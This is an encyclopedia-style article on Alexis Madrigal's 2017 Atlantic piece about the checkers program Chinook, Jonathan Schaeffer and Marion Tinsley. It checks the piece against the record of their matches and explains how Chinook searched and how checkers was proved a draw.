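# Alexis Madrigal's "How Checkers Was Solved": the 2017 Atlantic article on Chinook and Marion Tinsley

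## The article, the story it tells and how readers received it

*How Checkers Was Solved* is a magazine article by the American journalist Alexis Madrigal, published in The Atlantic in July 2017. It covers Chinook, a checkers-playing program from the University of Alberta in Canada, and the rivalry between Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that wrote the program, and Marion Tinsley, the champion Schaeffer wanted it to beat. Readers were sharing the article by 19 July, ten years to the day after Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) published *Checkers Is Solved*, their proof that the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Madrigal gives the date of the proof but does not mention the anniversary.

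Madrigal mostly covers technology, cities and trade, and came to checkers as an outsider. Madrigal had earlier been a staff writer at Wired and editor-in-chief of the media company Fusion, and later co-founded The Atlantic's COVID Tracking Project and wrote *The Pacific Circuit*, a book about Oakland and the global shipping business. Madrigal now co-hosts Forum, a current-affairs show on the San Francisco public radio station KQED.

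### The game

Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, count more than 150 documented games called "checkers". The article is about the one the British call draughts. Two players play on the dark squares of an 8×8 board. Each starts with twelve pieces on the three nearest rows, and the dark side moves first. A piece moves one square diagonally forward. It captures an enemy piece by jumping over it to the empty square beyond, and it can take several in one turn. Players must capture whenever they can. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can then move backwards too. A player with no legal move loses, usually because they have no pieces left. The players can also agree to a draw.

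Games between experts usually end in draws. Experts lose mainly by making mistakes the opponent can punish, and they make few. They can also prepare, because the unrestricted game has so few openings that players can memorise their own lines and the replies to them, as Swide explains in *double jump*, a report from a 2017 tournament. Serious matches therefore use three-move openings, chosen by lot from an approved list that held 144 sequences in the mid-1990s. Many of these favour one side slightly, so the players play each opening twice, swapping colours after the first game. Most games are still drawn. When Tinsley defended the world title against Walter Hellman in the 1950s, he won three games, lost none and drew 35, according to *Marion Tinsley*, a short biography by the University of Alberta's Chinook team.

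Programmers count in ply, where one ply is a single move by one player. Schaeffer and Madrigal often write "moves" when they mean ply. A program picks its move by search, which means looking ahead through the possible moves and replies. An endgame database stores the exact result (win, loss or draw) of every position with few enough pieces on the board.

### The champion and the programmer

Tinsley (1927–1995) came from Ironton, Ohio. As a boy he went to the public library for a book on mathematics and found two on checkers. He became a professor of mathematics in Florida and a lay minister. In the memorial essay *Marion Tinsley*, Schaeffer (1996) counts seven lost games in Tinsley's last 45 years, two of them to Chinook, and nine world championship matches, all of which he won. Opponents played him for a draw, which he found so dull that he once gave up the game for twelve years.

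Schaeffer was a good chess player with a doctorate in computer science, and his first game program, Phoenix, played chess. Madrigal writes that Schaeffer switched to checkers at a colleague's suggestion after Phoenix "crashed and burned" at the 1989 world computer championship. The future team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that later beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was assembling at the time. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* gives the same background but a different initial goal. In it, Schaeffer recalls that he "naively thought" he could solve checkers outright, and settled on beating Tinsley only after finding in 1989 that the game had far too many positions for his 16 megabytes of memory.

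Madrigal presents the proof as something Schaeffer undertook because Tinsley died. According to Scientific American, Schaeffer had wanted to solve the game from the start but had put it off. Both can be true, since Tinsley's death may have led Schaeffer to return to his earlier plan, but Madrigal's article doesn't mention that plan.

### The story in Madrigal's order

Madrigal begins near the end of the story, in August 1994, at the Computer Museum in Boston. Tinsley and Schaeffer sit at a board before an audience of fewer than twenty. The night before, Tinsley dreamt that God told him "I like Jonathan, too", and he worries that God no longer favors him alone. After six games, all draws, his stomach hurts so much that Schaeffer takes him to a hospital, which sends him away with an antacid. The next day an X-ray shows a lump on his pancreas. He withdraws, the title passes to Chinook, and he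 dies seven months later.

Madrigal traces Schaeffer's motive for everything that follows to his lost chance to win the match over the board. People kept telling Schaeffer that he could never have beaten Tinsley, because Tinsley was perfect. The only answer left was to build a program that really was perfect. "I wanted to get rid of the ghost of Marion Tinsley," he told Madrigal.

Madrigal then returns to the failed chess program and moves on to Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher whose checkers program of the 1950s was an early experiment in machine learning. Schaeffer began with Samuel's work, found he could not follow it exactly, and built a new system. Madrigal describes its endgame database and its search in a few paragraphs for readers who have never programmed. He also recounts how Schaeffer lay awake imagining victory over "the Terrible Tinsley", and how his wife noticed and said, "You're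 thinking about him again, aren't you?"

The portrait of Tinsley in the middle of the article is its best part. As a student at Ohio State University, he spent eight hours a day on checkers. He never married, and his mother lived with him well into the 1980s. He kept a magnetic board by his bed in case a new combination came to him at night, and he said his discoveries in the game came from nowhere, as his insights into Scripture did. He had once considered going to Africa as a missionary, until a woman told him that most people with such plans would not even talk to Black Americans. He became a lay minister at a mostly Black church, left Florida State University for the historically Black Florida A&M, and taught there for 26 years. Madrigal's only explanation for Tinsley's drive to play checkers is Tinsley's own, that he felt his parents preferred his sister and competed at mathematics and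 spelling to win them over.

Madrigal next describes the 1992 match in London, which Tinsley won after trailing. Derek Oldbury, perhaps the second-best player ever, had died shortly after losing to Chinook, and Tinsley joked to Schaeffer that the cause must have been "Chinookitis". Schaeffer did not laugh. Some people in checkers already thought it unseemly for a young man with expensive machines to beat frail old masters. Madrigal then retells the hospital story to show what Schaeffer missed. Tinsley says he is ready to go, and Schaeffer, still thinking about the match, does not understand that Tinsley means death. Schaeffer now says he is disappointed in himself and wishes he had made more of the friendship.

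The article covers the years of computation briefly. Schaeffer stopped work on the proof in 1997 and resumed in 2001, borrowing computers in places as far apart as Switzerland and Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Security staff at Livermore came to see him after noticing gigabytes of data leaving for Edmonton. He announced the result in 2007.

Madrigal then briefly mentions the people who still play, at the Honeysuckle Inn in Branson, Missouri, where "young Italians" are coming up. Swide, who attended the 2017 tournament there, identifies them as Michele Borghetti and Sergio Scarpetta. Swide counted 39 competitors, playing for a $20,000 purse, the largest in recent memory.

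The article ends with an imagined scene at Tinsley's grave in Ohio. Schaeffer says he would like to go there, and Madrigal imagines him looking down at the stone as if into a well. The headstone has a checkerboard in one corner and a reference to Hebrews 13:1, on brotherly love, in another. Madrigal continues to the next verse, about kindness to strangers, and calls Schaeffer "once one of those strangers". Madrigal does not explain the phrase, but a story in Schaeffer's memorial essay fits it. Schaeffer knew nobody when he arrived at the 1990 Mississippi Open, Chinook's first tournament against people. Tinsley came over, said Schaeffer looked like a checkers player, introduced him to the organisers and asked whether he needed help with the hotel.

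### Where the story comes from

Schaeffer appears to be the only person Madrigal interviewed. The article also draws on *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer's 1997 book about Chinook, and on old press coverage: the Chicago Tribune in 1985, The Independent and Sports Illustrated in 1992, and above all a 1993 profile in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the source of the remarks about Tinsley's parents. For Tinsley's time at Florida A&M, Madrigal relied on a yearbook and a local obituary, and he acknowledges that no reporter of the time asked Tinsley's Black students what they thought of him.

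Tinsley had been dead for 22 years when the article appeared, so all his words in it reached Madrigal through other people. What he said to Schaeffer in private seems to have come from Schaeffer, his opponent. Madrigal names no source for the dream that opens the piece. This secondhand sourcing is less damaging than it might be, because much of what Schaeffer reports reflects badly on him, and a man polishing his reputation would have left out the hospital. But the checkers players' side is missing. Madrigal writes that they came to despise Schaeffer and sent him taunting letters, which he notes is "by his own telling", but he quotes none of the players.

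### Reception

Few responses to the article are on record, and most are recommendations. The newsletter NextDraft featured it on 19 July under the heading *Da Vinci vs Code* and quoted Oldbury's tribute, which ranks Tinsley in checkers with Leonardo in science, Michelangelo in art and Beethoven in music. It then confused the two men, telling subscribers that a person couldn't beat Oldbury, whom Tinsley had beaten by nine wins to one. The Browser, a digest of good reading, included the article in *Nash Equilibrium, Hilary Mantel, Autism, Raphael, Checkers*. Seattle Review of Books' *The Sunday Post for July 23 2017* introduced it with the idea that the story of artificial intelligence is, for now, a story about human intelligence. A lifestyle blog listed it first among its links for the day, and the literary site Berfrois reprinted the paragraphs on draws and on Samuel.

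In a MetaFilter thread, *How Checkers Was Solved* (2017), fourteen people commented over about a day, one of them mainly to complain about a loud advertisement. They liked the human story. The comment with by far the most approval quoted the passage on Florida A&M and suggested that checkers may not have been the most interesting thing about Tinsley. Another reader was sad that the game had been solved and spoke of a "feeling of sterility".

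The sharpest complaint was about Madrigal's remark that it is hard to know what to make of Tinsley "from the perspective of the 21st century". The commenter asked whether people like Tinsley no longer existed, or whether people in the 20th century had found them ordinary. Someone else guessed that Madrigal meant clever religious people now seem strange. The complaint is fair, because the facts in the portrait are odd regardless of the century, and Schaeffer, who knew Tinsley in the 20th century, was already baffled by him.

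Readers also added information missing from the article. One pointed out that Tinsley had resigned his world title because the American and English federations would not sanction a match against a program. Schaeffer's memorial essay confirms this. The same reader explained that Tinsley welcomed Chinook because it played to win, while human opponents played safe against him. Another noted that checkers is only "weakly solved", meaning that perfect play is known from the starting position but not from every possible position.

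That last omission misled at least one well-prepared reader. Silverton Consulting's *Old world AI, Checkers, and The Champion*, a blog post by someone who had written a checkers program on punched cards in the early 1970s, concludes that Schaeffer had the solution to every possible position. He didn't, but the mistake is easy to make because Madrigal describes the goal as a program that "always knew the right move" and never mentions the limit. The post also wrongly claims that Chinook won a couple of games before Tinsley fell ill in 1994, though Madrigal clearly states that all six were draws.

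The article has lasted longest as a reference. Wikipedia's biography of Tinsley cites it for Oldbury's tribute and for Tinsley's unhappy childhood, so what he told a Philadelphia newspaper in 1993 now reaches most people at third hand. The only scholarly citation that is easy to find is in *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, which cites the article for the Leonardo comparison. Plaat wrote papers on game search with Schaeffer in the 1990s. Neither Schaeffer nor any prominent checkers player seems to have responded publicly to the article.

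The Atlantic printed a correction about the chinook, the warm wind that Schaeffer's team named the program after. The original text described the wind as blowing through Edmonton, and the corrected text describes it as sometimes blowing through Alberta.

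## The matches between Tinsley and Chinook, checked against the record

Tinsley and Chinook met at least five times between August 1990 and August 1994. The Chinook team published results and game-by-game reports soon afterward. These accounts agree with Madrigal's article about who won, but often differ from it on when and how, and on which title the players were contesting.

### The challenge and the title Tinsley gave up

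In August 1990 Chinook came second to Tinsley at the US championship in Tupelo, Mississippi. Madrigal places the event in "late 1990" and says the two drew six games there. Propp, a mathematician who watched their 1994 match in Boston, says in *Chinook*, an account of that match, that they drew four in Tupelo. Madrigal's figure may come from the Boston match, where they did draw six.

The biennial US championship decided who would challenge for the world title. Tinsley already held that title, so Chinook, the runner-up, earned the right to challenge him. Tinsley came to Edmonton to play a friendly match against Chinook, then less than two years old, in December 1990, which Madrigal dates to 1991. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) reports that Tinsley won by 7.5 points to 6.5, winning the tenth game and drawing the other 13. Madrigal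 describes the tenth game but leaves out the score, so his readers don't learn how close the match was.

The American Checker Federation and the English Draughts Association then ruled that computers were not eligible for the title. In 1991, Propp writes, they told Tinsley to defend the title against Derek Oldbury, the English champion. Tinsley was 64 and doubted he had the stamina for both opponents. He preferred the computer, so he resigned the world championship, which passed to Oldbury, and signed a contract to play Chinook. Schaeffer's memorial essay dates the resignation to 1992, but that must be a slip, because *Man Versus Machine*, his report on the London match, dates the contract to October 1991. The embarrassed federations created the Man-Machine World Championship, for a contest between the best human and the best computer, and named Tinsley World Champion Emeritus.

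*How Checkers Was Solved* says that in 1992 Tinsley "agreed to put his title on the line", but he had already resigned his human title. Leaving out the resignation also weakens the article's claim that in 1994 Chinook became the first program "to win a human world championship". Chinook won the Man-Machine title, which was created so that a computer would not play for the human one. The wording probably came from the Chinook team. In 1992 Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that Chinook had earned the right to play for a human world championship, which was a fair description of what second place in 1990 entitled it to.

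Madrigal could be defended with Schaeffer's argument in the memorial essay that crowning another human champion meant nothing while Tinsley was alive. On that view, whoever took Tinsley's title took the one that mattered. This seems right as a judgement of playing strength, but it isn't what the article says. The full story would also have suited Madrigal's portrait of Tinsley better, because Tinsley wanted a real opponent so badly that he gave up the world championship to get one.

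### London, August 1992

The match ran from 17 to 29 August at the Park Lane Hotel. It was the best of 40 games for a $10,000 prize, with 60 per cent going to the winner. Schaeffer predicted that Chinook would lose 4–0 or 5–1 and privately feared worse. Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws. The University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship* confirms this score, which Madrigal does not give.

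Schaeffer sat at the board and relayed the moves. His screen showed Chinook's estimate of the position in hundredths of a checker, so a score of 50 meant an advantage worth half a checker. Because he was a weak player, he had little other means of judging the position.

Tinsley won game 5. Chinook had followed an opening from a published manual that experts considered weak, fought back almost to equality and announced a draw. It then had two moves that seemed to draw and chose the one that looked harder for Tinsley to meet, but that move lost. Schaeffer found that the program would have seen the problem if it had searched for a few more minutes. In game 7 Tinsley missed a win, and he insisted until the next morning that the winning move, which he had rejected, only drew.

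Chinook won game 8 after Tinsley picked a move that appeared to simplify a complicated position. When he resigned and shook hands, most of the audience thought the players had agreed to a draw. Propp reports that Tinsley blamed "enormous fatigue".

Game 11 ended early because the software that displayed the board to the audience crashed, which also crashed Chinook. The backup computer could not search as deeply and chose a different move. The two sides agreed to call games 11 and 12 draws rather than argue over which move should stand. Game 12 is therefore counted among the 33 draws, although it was never played.

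Chinook went ahead in game 14, on Friday 21 August. Tinsley made one bad move, and the program eventually reached a position that its endgame database listed as a win. Several experienced masters hurried to the table and mistakenly congratulated Tinsley on a beautiful draw. Madrigal places this win in game 16, which was a draw. Both games were played on the same day, and Chinook was leading at the end of that day.

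### The forfeit

Madrigal says very little about game 18, which levelled the match. He writes that Chinook had "some sort of error", which forced the team to resign, and that Schaeffer still finds the episode too painful to describe. But Schaeffer had described it in detail about a month after it happened.

That Saturday morning the hall was well over 80°F, because the hotel had turned off the air conditioning overnight and left the lights on. In game 18 Chinook first calculated a large advantage for itself, then a much smaller one. The position was a known draw. The program had used 27 minutes on its first 16 moves and had 33 minutes for the next four. Then it stopped moving. The screen indicated that a move would come in 95 seconds, but none came. An internal alarm should have made the program play when time ran short, but the alarm also failed. With two minutes left, the team forced a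 move to see whether the program still worked, then stopped the clock and asked to meet Tinsley and the organisers.

The meeting agreed that Chinook could finish the game on a backup machine, but the team resigned anyway. They thought that Chinook deserved to play on if the heat had upset the computer, since the hotel would be to blame, but that they ought to resign if the fault was in the program. They couldn't tell which it was, so they gave up a drawn game out of sportsmanship. Madrigal is therefore wrong that the error forced them to resign. Propp also writes that Schaeffer "had to forfeit", and Schaeffer's own account does flatter him, but he wrote it within weeks, when Tinsley and the organisers could easily have contradicted him.

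The fault came back in game 20, when Tinsley offered a draw, and in game 22, which Chinook finished on a backup. This time the team kept the frozen program and examined it. Schaeffer suspected a deadlock, where a program waits for something that can never happen. Chinook ran on eight processors, and he thought the machine let only one of them print at a time. If the alarm interrupted a processor halfway through printing, the program would try to print its move and wait forever for the earlier job to finish. The team added code to prevent this and did not see the fault again. Schaeffer couldn't prove the theory or explain why the same software on the same machine had run for about 100 games without trouble before game 18. Tinsley told Propp with a smile that the team had never explained it.

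Schaeffer called that Saturday the turning point. If game 18 had ended in a draw, Tinsley would have started the second half a game behind and needed to take risks. Instead he had a free point. He spent Sunday at church and came back on Monday "revitalized", Schaeffer told Sports Illustrated (*A Checkered Career*, 1992). The team, meanwhile, had spent the weekend looking for the fault.

On Tuesday Tinsley won game 25. Chinook's opening book contained the opening only with White's moves in a different order, so the program had to calculate its own defence, and it played a poor one. Thirteen draws followed. The team, now a game down, began changing the program between rounds, first to steer it away from published play and later to discourage exchanges of pieces. In game 39 Chinook calculated that one move led to a draw, but it scored an untried alternative a hundredth of a checker higher, played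 that instead, and lost. Tinsley jumped up with his arms raised and called for three cheers for human beings, "and that includes Jonathan".

If Chinook had drawn game 18 instead of forfeiting it, and nothing else had changed, Tinsley would still have won the match 3–2. But other things probably would have changed, because Chinook would have been level after game 25 and the team would have had no reason to tinker with it in search of a win. On the other hand, Tinsley had thrown away a win in game 7, and Schaeffer tried to console himself that the forfeit evened things out. He ended his report by saying that the better player had won.

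### Boston, August 1994

In April 1994 Chinook played Oldbury and won three games to none, with nine draws. Madrigal doesn't mention that Oldbury was then the official world champion. So Chinook did beat a reigning human champion over the board, four months before Boston, though his title was not at stake. Chinook's team and Oldbury agreed to keep the score secret, and Tinsley knew only that Chinook had won. Oldbury died in July.

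In early August Tinsley and Chinook drew four more games at the US championship in Dallas. They tied for first place with Don Lafferty, Tinsley's friend and pupil, who took the title on tie-break. Tinsley had not shared first place in a tournament for more than 40 years.

The Boston match began on Monday 15 August. Lake (1994) announced online that day, in *Silicon Graphics World Checkers Championship*, that it would be the best of 30 games, but Madrigal writes "30 matches". Lake, who built Chinook's endgame databases, also reported that in game 2 Tinsley had to find the only move that saved him. Madrigal says only that the six games were draws, which leaves out how close Chinook came to winning on the first day.

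Propp's account supports the story of the dream that opens Madrigal's article. Tinsley mentioned the dream before play began, quoting God as saying "I love Jonathan too". But Propp presents this as goodwill towards Schaeffer, not as a sign that Tinsley's confidence was slipping.

Tinsley had abdominal pains during the night, and on Wednesday morning he sat down at the board and suggested "the unthinkable", that Lafferty finish the match for him. The organisers declared a rest day, and doctors at the hospital found nothing alarming. After another night of pain and little sleep, Tinsley resigned the match and the title on Thursday 18 August. According to Propp, he resigned without waiting for his test results and learned about the lump near his pancreas only when he went back to the hospital. Doctors diagnosed cancer the following Tuesday.

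Madrigal puts the X-ray before the withdrawal, so that Tinsley already "understood his fate" when he withdrew. Propp puts the withdrawal first, which is more credible. Propp wrote soon after the match, and Schaeffer (2009), in *One Jump Ahead*, thanks him for an "excellent article" and lists it among his sources. Schaeffer's memorial essay also puts the cancer diagnosis a week after the resignation.

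The two versions are only a few hours apart, but Tinsley gives up the match because he is dying in Madrigal's and because he is in pain and exhausted in Propp's. He may well have feared something worse, and telling Schaeffer "I'm ready to go" suggests that he was at peace with death. But nobody had yet told him he had cancer, and when the diagnosis came, his doctors thought it was treatable. In January 1995 he said he felt good and wanted a rematch that summer to regain his title. He relapsed within a week and died on 3 April. Madrigal's verdict that "the old man knew he was dying, and the younger didn't get it" is therefore harsher on Schaeffer than the evidence supports.

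The newspapers knew even less. *Machine Is King in Checkers Bout* (1994), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, correctly said that Chinook had become champion "by default". *Computer program beats human race at draughts* (Brown, 1994), published in The Independent four days after Tinsley's cancer diagnosis, said he had come down with "a bug".

Lafferty took Tinsley's place for a 20-game match. It ended with one win each and 18 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*, so Chinook kept the title. Lafferty and Chinook met again in January 1995 in Petal, Mississippi, where Chinook won one game and drew the other 31. Madrigal says that Lafferty "dueled with the computer" but gives neither result. The second match deserved a mention because it was the first Man-Machine title match Chinook won over the board.

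### How many games Tinsley lost

Madrigal counts five losses for Tinsley between 1950 and 1990 and calls game 8 in London the sixth. This agrees with the total of seven in Schaeffer's memorial essay, which includes both of Chinook's wins.

Other counts differ. In August 1994, in the discussion below Lake's announcement, Schaeffer wrote that Tinsley had lost nine games in 44 years, two of them to Chinook. Propp and Brown also give nine. Schaeffer doesn't explain why his total later fell to seven. Somebody may have added Chinook's two wins to a figure that already included them, but that is only a guess. Trimble, in *Books in Brief*, a Dallas Morning News review of Schaeffer's book, says three, which is lower than any of the other counts.

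Seven is the best figure for Tinsley's losses in recorded games. The essay says the figure also includes casual games, but nobody can have counted those reliably. Lafferty told Propp that he had beaten Tinsley once in their hundreds of undocumented private games, adding apologetically that it was late at night and Tinsley was tired.

### Which differences matter

The wrong game number in London, the wrong year for the Edmonton match and the two extra draws in Tupelo are minor errors that don't distort a reader's understanding of the contest. Leaving out the resignation matters more, because it makes Chinook seem to have won the title that the federations had refused to let it play for.

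The mistake about game 18 affects the portrait of Schaeffer. Madrigal shows a man so intent on beating Tinsley that he could see nothing else, yet when Schaeffer was leading the match and had permission to play on, he gave Tinsley the point. The order of events in Boston affects the portraits of both men. Madrigal bases the hospital scene and much of Schaeffer's regret on Tinsley knowing he was dying when he withdrew, but according to Propp's evidence, Tinsley had not yet heard about the lump.

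## How Chinook chose its moves and how checkers was proved a draw

Madrigal describes Chinook as having "two core components", a store of endgame positions and a search that looks ahead. Chinook's developers counted four: search, an evaluation function, endgame databases and an opening book. *How Checkers Was Solved* harmlessly treats the evaluation function as part of the search. But it never mentions the opening book, and it calls the endgame database a "book", a word programmers normally use for openings. The omission matters because opening mistakes caused all of Chinook's losses in London except the forfeit.

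### The playing program

In a minimax search, a program tries each of its moves, then each reply, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth and works back up, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Chinook used alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer but skips moves that cannot change it.

Suppose the program has two moves, A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +20 and +50 to the program, in hundredths of a checker. The opponent will pick the first, so A is worth +20. The program then turns to B and finds that the first reply leads to −30. B is worth at most −30, because the opponent can always choose that reply. That is worse than A, so the program drops B without looking at the other replies.

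The same thing happens at every level of a real search. With b moves in each position, looking d ply ahead means examining about b^d positions. Alpha-beta can cut that to about b^(d/2). With eight moves a turn and 20 ply, that reduces about 10^18 positions to about a billion. The program gets the full saving only if it looks at the best move first every time, so in practice it saves less.

In London, Chinook searched at least 19 ply ahead on average. For Boston it had twice as many processors, each five times as fast, which let it search at least two ply deeper. It also followed promising lines further, and Schaeffer and Lake report that it often analysed 30 ply deep or more.

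When the search stops before the end of the game, the program uses an evaluation function to score the position. Plaat traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Chinook's function added up 25 features, each multiplied by a weight, with different weights for four phases of the game. The team settled on the features and weights after long discussions with a checkers expert. Between the two matches, the team tested each feature and found some glaring errors. Alpha-beta search had hidden them because a wrong score is noticeable only if it reaches the top of the tree, and most wrong scores don't.

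A bigger problem was a trap called the two-for-one, in which a player gives up one checker and then jumps two. About half of Chinook's serious misjudgements came from stopping the search just before this happened. Recognising the trap could involve 28 of the 32 squares, too many for hand-written rules, so the team worked out eight million cases in advance and stored whether each contained a two-for-one in a one-megabyte table. When the table showed one, Chinook searched further. Together with a few simpler patterns, the table cut major errors by about three quarters.

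In 1992 the endgame database held about 40 billion positions, covering every position with seven or fewer pieces and a small share of those with eight. After the match, the team discovered that some entries were wrong and concluded that Chinook had been lucky not to lose the first game because of them. By the Boston match the database had grown to 148 billion positions, including all those with four pieces on each side. At the US championship that month, it even decided a game between Tinsley and Elbert Lowder, by showing that the position Tinsley was trying to win was a draw.

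With a database that size, Chinook could usually work out the result of a game within the first ten moves, and it was usually a draw. The program then had to choose among moves that all led to a draw. Some draws are much harder for a human to hold than others, so the team had the program rank the moves by searching again with the database switched off. All three of Chinook's wins against Oldbury came in games it had already reported as draws.

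For the opening book, the team made an agreement with Martin Bryant, whose program Colossus had a large library of published openings. Chinook spent several months checking the library with searches of at least 19 ply, and the team corrected several hundred positions as a result. Schaeffer and Lake put the book at 60,000 positions. The searches also found more than 2,000 possible "cooks", surprise moves that force an opponent to think for himself. The team went through these by hand and found moves in eight openings that would give Chinook a good chance of beating Tinsley, if he allowed them.

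### What counts as solving a game

This program could still lose, however strong it was. Schaeffer and Lake use the three levels of solving a game that the computer scientist Victor Allis defined in 1994.

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** someone has proved the result of perfect play from the start, but there may be no known way to play perfectly. In the board game Hex the first player wins, yet nobody knows the winning strategy on large boards.
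- **Weakly solved:** there is also a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position.
- **Strongly solved:** there is such a strategy for every position.

The last two must be achievable with a reasonable amount of computing. Without that limit, chess would already count as solved, since alpha-beta would eventually finish searching it.

Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers, meaning that they found a strategy that gets at least a draw from the starting position, with either colour, against any opponent. If the opponent blunders, the proof may not show how to win, because proving a draw doesn't require it. When Schaeffer told Madrigal "my computer program is perfect", he was right in the sense that it cannot lose. Chow (2007), in *Checkers is a draw*, pointed out this limit on a mailing list the day after the announcement, but said that perfect play from any given position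 was available only with eight or fewer pieces, when the correct figure was ten.

### Two attempts

The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* dates the break in the work to 1997–2001, as Madrigal does, but describes the first attempt more bluntly, as "unsuccessful". According to the 2007 paper, the work stopped after the team finished the eight-piece database in 1996, because the problem was still too hard. Other accounts by the team date that database to 1993 or 1994, but 1993 can't be right, since Chinook played in Boston in August 1994 with only part of it. Madrigal gives "19 years" of work, but the project lasted 18, from 1989 to 2007, and was paused for four or five of them.

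The article also gives the impression that Schaeffer borrowed computers around the world only after 2001. But in 1996 Schaeffer and Lake were already thanking Lawrence Livermore for its support, and the project used the most machines, more than 200, in 1992. It later needed fewer because computers had improved. The eight-piece database took seven years to compute the first time, but the team recomputed it in a month in 2001.

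The ten-piece database was ready in 2005, and the last branch of the proof closed on 27 April 2007, according to Scientific American. The journal Science had received the paper a week earlier.

### Backwards from the end

The proof works forward from the start of the game and backward from the end. The backward half uses retrograde analysis, which starts with the 120 positions that have only one piece on the board, where whoever owns the piece has won. The program then works out the result of every position with two pieces, then three, and so on.

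*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) explains how each stage works. The program first takes the positions in which a player can capture. The rules force the capture, which leaves fewer pieces, so the program can look up the result. This typically settles more than 60 per cent of the positions. For the rest, the program makes repeated passes through the data. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Each pass settles positions that the next pass can use. When a pass changes nothing, the remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win. Some batches needed more than 180 passes.

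The team could split the work into batches because some moves are irreversible. Captured pieces never return, and only kings move backwards. The program could therefore finish the positions where a side's most advanced checker was on the seventh row before starting on those where it was on the sixth.

The finished database covers all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces in 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. To save space, the team left out every position in which either side could capture, since a program can quickly recompute those, and stored each long run of identical results as a single count.

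To save space, it also recorded only whether each position was a win, loss or draw, not how many moves a win would take. Some wins are very long. Ed Gilbert, who wrote the checkers program KingsRow, found a ten-piece ending that takes 279 ply to win. Without move counts, Chinook could reach a position recorded as a win and then repeat moves without making progress, although the team had never seen this happen.

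### Forwards from the start

Fewer than one in ten million checkers positions have ten pieces. The forward half of the proof had to connect the starting position to these ten-piece positions. The forced-capture rule helped a great deal, because pieces leave the board quickly and most lines of play soon reach the database.

A program called the manager kept the tree of moves and used proof-number search to decide which positions to examine next. This method tests a yes-or-no claim, such as "Black can at least draw". The program gives each position a number, an estimate of the fewest further positions it would have to settle to prove the claim. When it is Black's turn, one good move is enough, so the program takes the lowest number among the positions Black can move to. When it is White's turn, Black needs an answer to every move, so the program adds the numbers up. It then works on whichever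 position offers the route to a proof with the fewest positions left to settle.

The proof used this "best-first" search. Madrigal says the team kept improving it in Chinook, but Chinook played using alpha-beta, which follows one line to its end before starting another.

The manager sent out several hundred positions at a time, and in the final year about 50 computers worked on them. On each position, a program called the solver first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds. If that didn't settle the result, it spent 100 seconds on a version of proof-number search that needs less memory. The solver returned a proven result, a partial one such as "at least a draw", or just Chinook's estimate of who was ahead.

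The manager used these estimates to postpone work. It began by treating any position where one side had a big enough advantage as a win for that side. In *Solving Checkers*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues report starting with a threshold of one and a quarter checkers for the White Doctor, the first opening they solved. Once the proof was complete on that assumption, the manager raised the threshold slightly and filled in the parts of the proof that were now missing. It repeated this until the proof no longer relied on any assumed wins.

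Most of the computing went into filling in the proof for positions that any expert would have considered decided. A losing player can sacrifice checkers just to delay reaching the database, and the proof has to follow every such line of play to the end.

To guide the search, the team gave the manager a line of best play from the checkers literature to explore first. The proof doesn't depend on this line, but without it the program wasted a lot of effort "flailing about".

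### Why 19 openings were enough

Players number the 32 dark squares, so 9-13 means a move from square 9 to square 13. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. The proof shows in two steps that 9-13 leads to a draw.

First, it shows that Black can't force a win with 9-13. If White replies 22-17, Black must capture with 13-22, and the computers proved that the resulting position is a draw.

Second, it shows that White can't win either. White has six other replies: 21-17, 22-18, 23-18, 23-19, 24-19 and 24-20. For each, the team found one answer that gives Black at least a draw. One is enough, so the proof leaves out Black's other answers. Together with the line that starts 22-17, these make seven three-move openings.

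Black can now be sure of a draw by playing 9-13, so the only question left is whether any of the other six first moves wins. To rule out a win for a move, the team needed one White reply that holds Black to a draw or worse. Against five of the moves, White has such a reply that also forces Black to make one particular capture, so the team had to solve only one opening for each.

The sixth, 12-16, was harder. White can force a capture there too, but human analysts thought the resulting position was winning for Black, and the computer's early results supported this. The team chose the reply 24-19 instead and had to examine all seven of Black's answers. That makes 19 openings in all (7 + 5 + 7). In 2005 the team had expected to need about 50.

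Madrigal writes that these were 19 "of the 300 tournament openings", but 300 is roughly the number of possible three-ply sequences. More than 100 of those duplicate others, and the approved tournament list had 144. The proof leaves most of the tournament openings undecided.

The same way of saving work explains how about 10^14 calculations could settle a game with 5×10^20 positions, or one calculation for every five million positions. Wherever the proof needs only one good move, it can ignore the alternatives and everything that follows from them. Many of the positions, such as one with 12 kings on each side, also can't occur in a real game.

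The figure of 10^14 is an estimate, based on a stored tree of about 10^7 positions and a search of about 10^7 more for each one. In 1996, Schaeffer and Lake had hoped that as few as 10^9 might be enough. Neither the database nor the search would have worked alone. The team estimated that a database of the whole game would fill 10^18 bytes, and that alpha-beta without a database would have to search about 10^21 positions even under very generous assumptions.

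### How far to trust the proof

Nobody can check 10^14 calculations by hand. The team expected sceptics and compared its result to the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Some mathematicians distrusted that proof. A reader soon raised a similar doubt below Aaronson's July 2007 blog post, *Checkers solved*, asking how anyone could know that the code was correct. Another replied that the code and proof were freely available and deserved about as much confidence as a fairly hard ordinary proof.

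The team had good reason to worry about errors in its databases. In 2001 the programmers Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the eight-piece database. When the two groups compared results, they found that a few thousand of Chinook's seven-piece positions were wrong. The team's tests had missed these errors because they looked for contradictions, and the wrong results were consistent with each other. In 2004 Schaeffer and colleagues wrote of the larger databases, "Are the databases correct? We do not know," and asked others to repeat the work. The team had also dealt with faulty memory, a broken processor and, at least once a month, files that changed while being copied.

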